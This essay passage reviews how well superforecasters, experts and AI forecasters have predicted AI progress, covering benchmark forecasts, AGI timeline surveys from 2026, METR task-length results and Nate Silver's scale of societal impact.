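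| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four failures, so they are not independent. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in green technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

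Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests one reason. Short-term forecasters may learn that things change more slowly than people think, which helps them predict next month's news but perhaps misleads them about the next ten years. The tournament offers some support for this, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. A good short-term record is therefore little reason to trust someone's views on long-term risks.

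Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule's success is not specific to AI, since many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who extends a trend also has to decide which years to count. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, and progress stayed on the faster one. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

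Todd's review covers about 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, while experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, some 28 years after it happened.

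Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, yet they also underestimated AI, so human stubbornness can't be the whole explanation.

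These failures mostly concern what AI can do. Forecasts of its wider effects have been better. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. An earlier review for Open Philanthropy of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. A general rule such as "AI always moves faster than people expect" would not have corrected these forecasts.

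The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel in April and May 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert dates AGI to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047. The survey defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considers 80 percent likely. Combining that probability with the median dates gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

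It is too early to tell whether those dates are accurate, but AI systems nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI system could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

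The panel also had to choose a reference class for AI's effect on society by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 and the same chance to levels 9 and 10 combined. A change at level 9 or above would count as transformative.

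In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often picked the level of credit cards as the most likely, but nine months later they most often picked the level of electricity. News about AI presumably caused the shift, since the history of credit cards and electricity had not changed.
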